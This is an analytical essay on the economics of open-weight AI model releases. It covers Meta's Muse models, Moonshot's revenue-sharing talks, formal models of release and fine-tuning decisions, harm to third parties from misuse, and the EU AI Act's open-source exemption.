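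Meta launched its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction from users and in independent rankings. At first only selected partners could use the API, so most firms that had built on Llama could neither download the new model nor use it in their own software. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the Muse family would include new open-source models.

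Meta began to publish weights again four months later:

| 2026 | Model | Can firms download it? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | No |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| October | Muse Wonder | No |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Yes, under Meta's own licence |

Meta trained Glimmer by distillation from Muse Spark, according to a model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Optime 30B*. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has none of Llama's special conditions. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that, on the day of the release, Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones, and Meta said it would launch more soon.

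Muse Spark Open is a much larger model with less generous terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, which implies some must pay or negotiate. The open model has the same base as the closed Muse Spark 1.3 but more safety training, because a downloaded copy runs without Meta's outer safeguards. A firm that has tested Muse Spark through Meta's API should therefore test the open version separately before relying on it.

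Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, to itself. This is close to the pattern that AI Frontiers described a year earlier. Firms that build on Meta's weights can expect useful models, but not necessarily its best one.

### What a firm built on Llama keeps

If the forty-person insurance-claims company had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on its own claims in 2025, it would still have had its copy of Llama, its fine-tuned weights, its training examples and the tests it had written when Meta launched Muse Spark. The examples and tests would probably be the most valuable, because the company could reuse them with any model.

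The company had lost the prospect of a Llama 5, but it would have had to repeat its fine-tuning for a new Llama anyway, just as it would for Qwen. A Llama 5 might still have saved it some trouble with licences and with prompts tailored to Llama.

Meta's new open models are also a poor match for this company. At four bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 4 gigabytes of memory, Glimmer 15 and Muse Spark Open about 408. A company that chose a small Llama because it ran on a cheap graphics card could perhaps move to Glimmer with a better card, but Muse Spark Open needs far more expensive equipment. Meta suggests two high-end Apple desktops with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

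The company could also rent Muse Spark Open from a host. At the launch price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, its billion tokens of claims and 100 million tokens of drafts would cost $1,675 a month, a little over half of what Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost. But the company would have to send its claims to the host, and it may have downloaded Llama to avoid sending them outside.

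Support for Llama has faded more slowly than the model itself. In August 2026, the developer site that hosts Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still offered documentation for Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the pages for Muse. But Meta's engineers are putting new work into Muse. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, describes faster code for Muse Spark Open's calculations and a ready-made way to fine-tune the model with TorchTitan, a PyTorch training tool.

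A company that uses Llama would probably lose little by missing out on such tuning. Meta's new code ran individual operations up to 3.95 times as fast, but on AMD's chips it raised the whole model's output by only 3%. Outsiders can also do this tuning for Llama themselves, since the tools are open. Falling behind newer models is a bigger disadvantage, but the company would face that even if Meta had never changed its policy.

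### Where Llama's users went

Nobody seems to have counted the firms that left Llama. The closest evidence is the number of adaptations developers have shared, which by August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, was more than 160,000 for Alibaba's Qwen, 140,000 for Llama and 38,000 for models from the French company Mistral. Llama came out several months before Qwen and got far more publicity in the West, so Qwen's lead suggests that many developers were choosing it for new work.

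These totals can't show whether anyone stopped using Llama, because a derivative stays in the count even after its maker does. The totals also may not be comparable with later ones. Hugging Face's count for Qwen a year later was "more than 150,000", which would mean no growth if both counts used the same method.

Qwen had already overtaken Llama by this measure eight months before Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, so Meta's change of policy can't explain the shift up to that point, although the hints about paywalls that summer may have encouraged it. Llama's middling results are a simpler explanation. Developers who wanted a better open model had several to choose from, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as its first open language model in five years.

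Accounts of the best-documented firms don't describe a move away from Llama. Airbnb customised Qwen, and Cursor and Harvey built on Kimi. Surveying firms about which model each of their products used in 2024, and which it uses now, would show directly whether they had moved. The survey could also cover whether they moved before or after April 2026 and how many weeks of work the move took.

### Open release as a way to govern other firms

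A developer could use an open release to shape what other firms do, even though it gives up direct control of each copy. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) makes a similar argument, drawing on research on global value chains, which studies how a leading firm, such as a clothing brand, directs the work of suppliers it does not own. Foster sees open release as a form of outsourcing, in which the developer leaves parts of AI production to outside firms and the published model then shapes its relations with them. Foster calls the motive "strategic market openness".

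Foster takes a middle position between people who expect open models to help smaller firms catch up and critics who say the openness disguises the power of large companies. In Foster's view, even a partly open model can lower a firm's costs and help it build skills, but it can also leave the firm dependent on the developer. Competition for technological leadership may also lead developers to give away more than they otherwise would.

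The idea of control is hard to apply to Llama. A clothing brand has power over a factory because the factory needs its orders, but Meta buys nothing from the firms that use Llama. It can influence them only through the licence, the promise of future versions and the tools they learn to use. A firm that disliked the licence could download a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 instead. The promise of future versions gave Meta little influence once other developers were publishing better models.

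Meta's influence through tools was weaker still, partly because making PyTorch common property had made Llama easier for firms to replace. The PyTorch Foundation now also hosts vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and says that new models work with it on the day they are released. A firm that moves from Llama to Qwen can therefore keep much of its software and its engineers' skills.

Foster's account of why developers publish has held up better. The paper argued in September 2025 that openness was likely to remain central to AI and might expand. Muse Spark looked like a counterexample seven months later, but Meta was publishing weights again by August, and Zuckerberg's stated reason was competition with China. This fits strategic openness well, so a firm should expect Meta to publish when doing so helps it compete with its rivals.

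Meta may have more influence over the hosts of its models than over the firms that download them. The day after Muse Spark Open came out, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens. Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2* gives the same two prices for Meta's closed model. The new licence may require hosts to share revenue or charge a set price, or the hosts may have copied Meta's price for the first day. If they still charge the same amounts a year from now, after prices for comparable models have fallen, Meta's terms would probably be the reason.

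## What the developer loses and what comes back to it

Moonshot, like Meta, wants to earn money from copies of its models that other companies run. It has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue they would earn from selling Kimi K3. The talks were at an early stage in August 2026, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The companies had not settled which revenue to count, how to audit the tokens sold or what usage data Moonshot would receive. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers already has the sales and usage data.

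### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes its weights loses revenue from customers who would otherwise have paid it for access. The loss is smaller if the developer could not have served them. Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Hosts with their own servers could sell to the people Moonshot was turning away.

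Assume that $1 million worth of K3 tokens costs $600,000 to produce. Moonshot would keep $400,000 if it sold them itself, and $300,000 if a host sold them and paid the full 30%. Whether Moonshot gains from the host's sales depends on where the host's customers came from:

| Host's customers who would have bought from Moonshot | Moonshot's gain if the host pays 30% | Moonshot's gain if the host pays nothing |
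|---|---|---|
| All | −$100,000 | −$400,000 |
| Half | +$100,000 | −$200,000 |
| None | +$300,000 | $0 |

Licence income still seems to be small. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of tokens, took in about $7.7 million in 2025. That is below the $20 million at which a hosting firm needs an agreement with Moonshot.

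Other Chinese developers have tried different approaches. Alibaba added a revenue threshold to the licence of its largest Qwen3.8 model but left the small one under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro and raised its peak-time price by 350%, relying on its low costs to keep customers from leaving. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026 and usage still grew by 400%, according to 虎嗅网. If the increase applied to all traffic, its API revenue grew about ninefold. Publishing weights evidently doesn't prevent a developer from charging more when demand is growing quickly.

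Releasing a model's weights also helps the developer's rivals. DeepSeek made its six smaller R1 models from Qwen and Llama, so Alibaba and Meta supplied the starting point for a competitor's products. Rivals can distil a closed model too, but they don't get its weights.

The developer also loses its say in how people use the model, and it can no longer withdraw or repair the copies they have taken. It gives up the chance to wait and see as well, since it can't reverse a release but could have kept the weights private this year and still published them next year.

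### What can come back

A company that also sells other products, such as Alibaba with cloud computing or Nvidia with chips, can earn some of the money back through them. Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the coalition behind the July open-weights letter accepts that open weights may reduce model developers' margins, but argues that they enlarge the markets for chips, cloud computing and business software. A developer that sells none of these would gain little from larger markets for them.

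Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, gave further reasons why a large technology company might choose openness. Openness could help it attract scarce AI researchers, build a reputation for technical leadership and influence the standards that the rest of the industry adopts. They had Meta in mind, and doubted that its commitment to openness would last. Outside engineers may also improve the technology, as chip makers did with PyTorch, and what they learn may help the developer train a better model next time.

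Some developers earn a good deal while publishing their weights. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June 2026, and a new funding round valued the company at more than $30 billion. Nobody knows what Moonshot would have earned with closed models, since it might have kept more of its customers or never attracted them. Dotan (2026) reports that doubts about the business model led several American developers to retreat from open releases.

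### Which models developers release

If developers weigh these gains and losses, their choices should follow a pattern. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, the paper that also studied GitHub activity after the first Llama, looked for one among 86 language models. The main equation is

chance of release = a + b × (model's score − best open model's score) + controls.

The scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge marked out of 100. Habibi estimated b at about −0.01, so a model that beats the best open one by 20 points is about 20 percentage points less likely to be published than a model that matches it. Once Habibi accounted for this lead, the model's own score made almost no difference to its chance of being published.

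Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than universities and other non-profit developers. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to publish than other companies, enough to cancel out their gap with non-profit developers. These are correlations in a small sample, and Habibi could include only models with an MMLU score. But the results fit Meta's later decision to publish Muse Spark Open and keep Muse Wonder closed.

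Habibi's explanation is a model of a company that owns some of the applications that could use its AI. If the company keeps the AI closed, it can charge everyone else for access, but only its own work improves the AI. If it releases the AI, it loses that income, but outsiders help improve the AI. The company compares the current and future value of both choices, and it can delay a release but never reverse one. It releases the AI when its lead over the best open alternative is below some threshold.

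The threshold depends on the company's size in an unexpected way. In a much simpler version of the model, outsiders' improvements would add $400 million a year to profits across all applications if outsiders owned every application, and proportionally less if they owned fewer. The company receives a fraction of that gain equal to its share of applications. Keeping the AI closed would earn the company $60 million a year if outsiders owned every application, and this too would shrink in proportion to their share.

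| Company's share of applications | Gain from outsiders' improvements | Access fees given up | Net effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19m | $57m | −$38m |
| 50% | $100m | $30m | +$70m |
| 95% | $19m | $3m | +$16m |

A small company has too few uses for a model to benefit from a better one. A very large company benefits from any improvement, but hardly any outsiders are left to contribute one. Release is most attractive to companies between these extremes, and Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies are among them, because language models have so many uses. For example, Microsoft's patent applications on generating language covered only 12% of the technology categories that appeared in all patent applications on the subject.

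The model also gives a reason to be suspicious of what companies tell policymakers. A company with a small lead expects to join the open-source community, so it gains when that community is productive. With a large lead, the same company would prefer a weak community, because slower progress among open rivals lets it charge more. It might then support restrictions on open models for commercial reasons while citing safety.

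The least realistic assumption is that a released model improves as outsiders use it. That is roughly true of software like PyTorch but not of Llama, so any benefit to Meta has to come through its next model.

### Jamison and Yu's measure of openness

Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate that benefit in *Competing for the Future of AI*. They tracked 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI on Hugging Face between July 2023 and October 2025, counting how many developers built on each one every month.

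Each model received 0, 0.5 or 1 for six features: its weights, its licence, disclosure of its training data, disclosure of its design, how easily others can fine-tune it and how easily they can run it. The average is the model's openness score. Llama 3.1 70B received 0.5 each for its licence and training data disclosure and 1 for each of the other four features, so its score is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83.

Every model in the sample got full marks for the openness of its weights. The study therefore compares more open releases with less open ones, and cannot directly show what a developer gains or loses by publishing weights.

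Some of the scores also look wrong. The marking scheme gives full marks to the MIT licence, yet DeepSeek-R1, which has that licence, got half. Llama 3.2 3B got full marks, but its licence, which Meta wrote, should have earned half. More seriously, models get extra marks for running on ordinary hardware, so small models count as more open than large ones under the same licence. Small models are also cheaper for hobbyists to adapt, so the apparent effect of openness could partly be an effect of size, which the adoption equation leaves out.

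### From adoption to the next model

Leaving out some controls, the adoption equation is

log(model's share ÷ share choosing none) = 11.1q + 6.5O − 14.9qO − 0.13 × price,

where q is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and O is its openness. Jamison and Yu assume that one potential adopter in three chooses none of the models.

For a model of median quality (0.17), going from half marks to full marks on one feature raises the ratio on the left by about 39%. The effect shrinks as quality rises and turns negative above 0.43. For the best model in the sample (0.575), the same change lowers the ratio by 16%. Jamison and Yu suggest that few developers have the equipment to use a large model's openness. That would explain an effect of zero, but it is harder to see why more openness would drive developers away.

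The second equation links adoption to the quality of the developer's next model:

next q = 0.51 × current q + 0.0005 × developers building on the current model + 0.034 × log(size of next model) + owner effect.

A hundred more developers would add 0.05 to the next model's quality, which is a lot when the median is 0.17. The average model in this part of the study had only 24 developers, which would add about 0.012. The evidence for the link is weak, since it rests on 62 pairs of models and is significant only at the 10% level. The equation also does not control for the date. Models in general improved over these two years while more people were building on them, and that alone could make popular models appear to have better successors.

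It is also unclear how the knowledge would get back to the developer. Jamison and Yu mention published fine-tuning methods, data and reports of faults. But Alibaba presumably learns little from Airbnb, which runs its own copies of Qwen, and Moonshot has to negotiate with cloud companies for usage data. Closed developers can also learn from their customers, sometimes more directly, so openness helps the next model only if the developer learns more than it would have through an API.

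### How the long-run value is inferred

Jamison and Yu's main finding is that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to future benefits. This step assumes that developers choose well, meaning that each one opens its model up to the point where

cost of a little more openness = immediate benefit + future benefit.

If the cost is 80 and the immediate benefit is 30, the future benefit must be 50. Nobody has observed that 50, so it would include anything else that led the developer to be open, such as a wish to please researchers or a mistake. Meta's retreat from Llama in April 2026 is a good reason not to rule out mistakes.

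The factor of 80 is also inferred, because the study has no data on any developer's revenue or costs. Jamison and Yu first set the immediate value of one adopter at 2.5, in arbitrary units. They then estimated the costs that would best explain how open the developers had chosen to be, ignoring any future benefits. Finally, they held those costs fixed, allowed for future benefits and estimated the value of an adopter again. It came out at 0.03, about one-eightieth of the original value.

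Jamison and Yu therefore estimate the costs with a calculation in which only the present matters, then use those costs to argue that the future matters most. They considered repeating the procedure until the two values agreed, but found it numerically unstable. Starting from 5 instead of 2.5 harmlessly doubled the costs and both kinds of benefit, but starting from 1 caused a problem by cutting the main cost figure from 105 to 0.0016. They report that future benefits still made up most of the total in each case.

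Even that reassurance is limited, because the two benefits can barely be separated in the equation. The future benefit is the immediate one multiplied by the quality of the next model and some constants, and Jamison and Yu acknowledge in an appendix that the two are nearly proportional. A small error in either could shift much of the estimated value from the present to the future. The study gives a reasonable account of why a developer might accept a loss today, but it is not evidence that Meta or DeepSeek recovered the money.

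The results for individual companies are somewhat more informative. Only Alibaba showed a clear immediate benefit, which makes sense for a company with a cloud business. But the estimate for DeepSeek was so imprecise that the true effect could be higher than Alibaba's.

### Evidence from companies that publish software

Share prices are a more direct measure of whether the owner gains, although the best study covers software rather than AI models. Emery, Lim and Ye examined how investors value the open-source projects that American listed companies publish on GitHub, and found that the publishing companies gained while their peers gained little.

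*The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* (2025), a set of discussion slides on an earlier version of the study, gives the sample as 1,281 companies and 168,000 projects. Companies that published projects were 18% of listed firms but accounted for 80% of the research spending. Most of them presumably had many other products that a free project could help sell, so the finding applies better to Amazon or Meta than to Moonshot. The slides also include the objection that the results are correlations. A company might publish a project when it is about to launch a product, and investors could be reacting to the product.

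A release could have had many spillovers even though the gain for peers was small. A competitor may save money by using the code but lose customers to a stronger rival, and its share price would reflect only the net effect. Firms in other industries could also use the project.

*Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development* reports a 4–5% rise in gross margin among American high-tech firms that began developing products openly on GitHub. The gain came from higher labour productivity and depended on how much outsiders contributed. A model developer should gain less, since outsiders contribute less to its product than to open-source software.

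### Three meanings of "offset"

The claim that the gains from a release offset the loss of control could mean that the developer recovers what it gave up, that the developer and downstream firms gain when counted together, or that society gains once harm to everyone else is included. One release can pass some of these tests and fail others.

Suppose a developer's customers pay $50 million a year for a closed model that costs $20 million to run. The developer then publishes the weights, and hosts begin to sell the same service at cost. The developer loses $30 million in profit, and its customers save the same amount. The lower price attracts new customers, who benefit by $10 million more than they pay, and the developer makes an extra $12 million from its other products. Criminals also use the model, costing their victims $30 million.

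| | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Developer | −$18m |
| Downstream firms | +$40m |
| Developer and downstream firms together | +$22m |
| Victims of misuse | −$30m |
| Everyone | −$8m |

The developer does not recover its loss, but the two groups have a combined gain. Society still loses because of the cost of misuse. If misuse cost only $5 million, society would gain $17 million.

Most of the developer's loss in this example is a transfer, because customers keep the money it can no longer charge them. That is why the second test is easier to pass than the first. Downstream firms could pay the developer $25 million to publish the model, and both sides would still be better off. But thousands of firms would have to agree, and each would prefer the others to pay. Moonshot's revenue-sharing deals partly solve this problem, because Moonshot has to bargain with only a few large hosts.

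The first test still matters to downstream firms because the example starts with a model the developer has already trained. A developer that keeps losing money on its releases may stop publishing or training models. Its customers would then lose future models that might have been worth more to them than the $40 million.

Nobody has measured everything a developer loses and gains from a real release. Zhao's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 leaves out DeepSeek itself, which has no share price, and the Hugging Face studies don't measure profits.

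### Harm to third parties

Rival developers also lose from a release, but when MiniMax loses a sale to a cheaper open model, the customer saves money. Crime victims' losses bring no offsetting gain to firms that build on the model, as when a cyberattack closes a hospital for a week and patients lose care.

The hospital has no contract with the developer or with any firm that uses the model properly, so its losses don't appear in any of their accounts. The insurance-claims company saves the same amount by moving from Claude to Kimi whether or not a criminal has downloaded Kimi's weights.

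Closed models also harm outsiders, and most of that harm doesn't reduce their developers' profits. But the developer of a closed model can shut down an abuser's account and correct the model for every user. It may also lose customers if its service becomes known for fraud, so it bears some of the harm itself. With an open model, investigators may not even be able to tell which model a criminal used.

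Legal liability would make the developer pay more of the cost, but not all of it. If a release creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $20 billion of damage, the expected cost is $20 million a year. Yet there is a 99% chance that no attack happens in the first decade, which would leave the developer with a clean record. If an attack did happen, a developer worth $1 billion could pay for only a twentieth of the damage.

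The right measure is the additional harm a release makes possible. If a similar model is already public, a criminal gains little from a second one, so the first open model to reach a dangerous skill matters most. Open models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills, which gives defenders some months to prepare while closed developers can still restrict access.

Some of the benefits of open release also don't show up in profits. According to Caixin Global, the open-weights coalition argues that closed models are just as open to abuse, and that public weights help people work together to find faults and defend against attacks. The first claim is too strong, given what the developer of a closed model can do about abuse, but the second is plausible. If a volunteer uses an open model to find a flaw in software that every hospital runs, the hospitals benefit without paying anyone. Whether such benefits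 exceed the harm depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws that attackers can find, which probably differs between, say, a web browser and the control system of an old power station.

Habibi's estimates suggest that developers did not give danger much weight when deciding what to publish. If they had, more capable models should have been less likely to be released openly, regardless of what competitors offered. Instead, the decision depended on a model's lead over open rivals, not on capability itself. But most of the models in the study were too weak to do great damage, so even a cautious developer might have published them. Repeating the study with models from 2026 would be a much better test of whether developers consider danger.

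## The EU's exemption for open-source models and other rules

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a small extra reason to publish a model, because a model that counts as open source requires less paperwork. The Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine developers for breaking those rules since 2 August 2026.

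### What the exemption removes

A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market under its own name is the model's provider, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out providers' duties as amended in July 2026. A separate article covers providers' representatives, and others add duties for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".

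| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documents for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
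| Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The rule in the second row directly affects downstream firms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those documents cover the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the origin of its training data. The forty-person insurance-claims company could therefore receive less information about an exempt open model than about a closed one. It could test the weights itself, but it could not learn where the training data came from that way.

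The exemption also does not cover products built on the model. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, can count as high-risk, and duties for such systems begin in December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Those duties will apply whether the software runs on Qwen or Claude. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* describes a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, but it excludes high-risk systems and would not help a company like Harvey, which sells its software commercially.

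### Many open-weight models do not qualify

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. This is less than the Open Source Initiative asks for, since the developer can keep its training code private. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the licence condition strictly, ruling out research-only licences, limits based on the number of users, and requirements to get a separate licence for particular commercial uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

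Llama 3.2 fails this test because companies with more than 700 million users need Meta's permission. Kimi K3's rule about displaying the model's name might pass as attribution, but the separate agreement Moonshot requires from large hosting firms would not. Muse Spark Open probably fails too, given its "limited commercial terms". Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B both use Apache 2.0, which is a suitable licence.

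The developer must also not make money from the model in certain ways. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists several, including charging commercial users while letting academics use the model for free, charging for updates, and charging for hosted access. It is unclear how the condition on hosted access applies to DeepSeek, which gives away its weights but sells API access.

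Finally, no model with systemic risk qualifies for the exemption, however open it is. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this and the Commission can add models below that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time would cross the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. The open models that come closest to replacing the best closed ones are therefore the most likely to lose the exemption.

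### When a firm that adapts a model becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose the claims company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

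so the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of old claims takes 4.8 × 10^18, which is one fifty-thousandth of that. The company would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, or more than 400 years of claims at its present rate.

Harvey is much closer. It trained Tenet on about 150 chips for two months, which comes to about 8 × 10^23 operations if each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second. When a firm can't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model, the European Commission applies a fixed threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, about four times Harvey's total. For any other model it is a third of 10^23, and Harvey's total is more than twenty times that. The fixed thresholds are therefore stricter for firms that adapt weaker models, and Harvey would have good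 reason to estimate how much computing was used to train Kimi K3 if it sells Tenet in Europe.

A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the firm also takes on the risk assessment and the other duties in the table's last row. The Commission thinks few modifications are this large today, but expects the number to grow as firms spend more on adapting models. Cursor is more likely than most firms to have crossed the threshold, because it continued Kimi's pretraining before starting reinforcement learning.

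A firm can also become a provider without training anything, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU and the firm then builds the model into a product sold there. Llama 4's ban on European companies using its multimodal models comes close to such an exclusion, but it exempts end users, so Meta probably remains the provider.

### The fine-tuning game

To predict whether such rules change what developers release, economists need a model of how developers and the firms that adapt their work depend on each other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, proposed a simple one. A generalist trains a model to performance B, and a specialist adds F by fine-tuning it. Every unit of performance brings in one unit of revenue. Before either firm invests, they agree on the generalist's share of that revenue, s. Their profits are

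generalist: s × (B + F) − g × B²

specialist: (1 − s) × (B + F) − h × F²,

where g and h measure how expensive the work is. Each firm invests until a little more performance would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue, which gives

B = s ÷ 2g and F = (1 − s) ÷ 2h.

Suppose general training costs twice as much as fine-tuning (g = 2 and h = 1) and a unit of revenue is $240 million.

| Generalist's share | Revenue from base model | Revenue from fine-tuning | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
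|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $120m | $0 | $60m |
| One-third | $20m | $80m | $30m | $40m |
| Two-thirds | $40m | $40m | $40m | $20m |
| All | $60m | $0 | $30m | $0 |

A generalist that could set the terms would take two-thirds of the revenue. If it took all of it, the specialist would do no work and the generalist's profit would fall by $10 million. Combined profit is highest when the generalist takes one-third.

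The game's weakest assumption is that the cost of fine-tuning does not depend on how good the base model is. In the first row, the specialist therefore earns $60 million with no base model, but Harvey could not have built a legal model from nothing for the price of adapting Kimi. The row also implies that a developer with no share of the revenue trains nothing, yet Alibaba received nothing from Airbnb and kept releasing Qwen models.

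Laufer and colleagues also consider many specialists at once. Some improve the model, as Harvey did, some sell it without improving it, as a hosting firm may, and others decide not to use it.

### Adding a regulator

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, start with a model that the generalist has already trained and let it choose how open to make it, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A regulator has announced how open a model must be to count as open source, and a penalty for any model below that threshold. With openness w and final performance P, the profits are

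generalist: (e × w + s × (1 − w)) × P − B × w − k × P × (1 − w) − penalty

specialist: (1 − s × (1 − w)) × P − (P − B)² ÷ w − k × P × w.

The generalist pays the penalty only if w is below the threshold. Openness reduces what it can collect from the specialist, but earns it a reputational reward, e, and moves the cost of running the model, k, to the specialist. For the specialist, openness makes improvement cheaper. The specialist's best choice is

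P = B + w × (1 − s × (1 − w) − k × w) ÷ 2.

In the paper's main example, B and e are 0.1 and k is 0.05. Without regulation, the generalist keeps the model closed, the firms split the revenue about equally, and the specialist adds almost nothing. The regulator then sets the threshold at 0.6 and the penalty at 0.05. The generalist now opens the model to 0.6 and its negotiated share rises to 97%, though that share applies only to the part of the revenue that openness leaves it able to charge for. Final performance rises from 0.102 to

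0.1 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.388 − 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.275.

The first two rows of this table give the profits from that example, with a unit worth $1 billion. The other rows are calculated with the same formulas under different rules.

| Openness required | Penalty | Generalist's decision | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Keeps it closed | $48m | $48m |
| 0.6 | $50m | Opens it to 0.6 | $58m | $109m |
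| 0.6 | $20m | Keeps it closed and pays | $38m | $38m |
| 1 | $50m | Keeps it closed and pays | $23m | $23m |
| 1 | $100m | Withdraws it | $0 | $0 |

The penalty raises both firms' profits because it makes the generalist's promise to open the model believable. The firms agree on a revenue split before the generalist decides whether to open the model. Without the penalty, a generalist with a 97% share would earn $92 million by keeping the model closed and $58 million by opening it. It would keep the model closed, leaving the specialist with $3 million, so the specialist would never accept that split. The $50 million penalty cuts the profit from a closed model to $42 million, so the generalist would open it. A contract that bound the generalist to publish the model could do the same without a regulator.

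At that split, the penalty has to exceed about $34 million to work. Qiu and colleagues give a general formula for this cut-off, but it yields $195 million here and contradicts their example. The formula assumes that final performance is the same whether the model is open or closed, but the whole benefit of opening it comes from the specialist's improvements.

The last three rows show how a rule can do harm. A $20 million penalty is too small to change the release, so it only makes both firms poorer. If the rule requires full openness, complying would cost the generalist $42.5 million more than it would earn, however the firms split the revenue, so it pays the penalty instead. If the penalty is larger than everything the closed model earns, nobody gets the model. A stricter definition has no effect on a developer that was already more open than the new threshold.

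Real definitions of open source vary widely in strictness. Singapore's proposed 2024 framework, which the paper cites, calls for an open-source developer to supply all the code and data needed to retrain the model, so its threshold would be close to 1.

The model's starting performance also matters. In these formulas, fine-tuning can add at most about half a unit, which is almost a sixfold increase for a model that starts at 0.1 but only a 10% increase for one that starts at 5. With a base of 1 instead of 0.1, a higher threshold still leads the specialist to do more work, but the specialist's gain comes partly at the generalist's expense. The paper compares this with Meta, which gave up licence income on Llama while others built on it.

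### Rules on competition between downstream firms

Governments can also regulate the market in which downstream firms sell. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study two rivals that fine-tune the same provider's model, and give Harvey and Thomson Reuters as examples because both had built on OpenAI's models. The provider keeps the weights. It sets one price for fine-tuning and another for inference, then each firm decides how much data to train on, and finally the firms set their own prices. Demand for a firm's product is

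1 − price − m × (price − rival's price) + quality + n × (quality − rival's quality).

A rule that makes companies show their full price up front should raise m, because customers can compare prices more easily. A rule against exaggerating what an AI product can do should raise n.

More price competition can leave customers worse off. Suppose the base model has no quality of its own and n is zero. The provider's computing cost is 0.16 times the square of the amount of data, and each firm's cost of preparing the data is 0.27 times that square. This table shows the solutions for m = 0 and m = 0.5, first with these costs and then with both doubled.

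| | Low costs, m = 0 | Low costs, m = 0.5 | High costs, m = 0 | High costs, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Quality from fine-tuning | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Consumers' gain | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Each firm's profit | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Provider's profit | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

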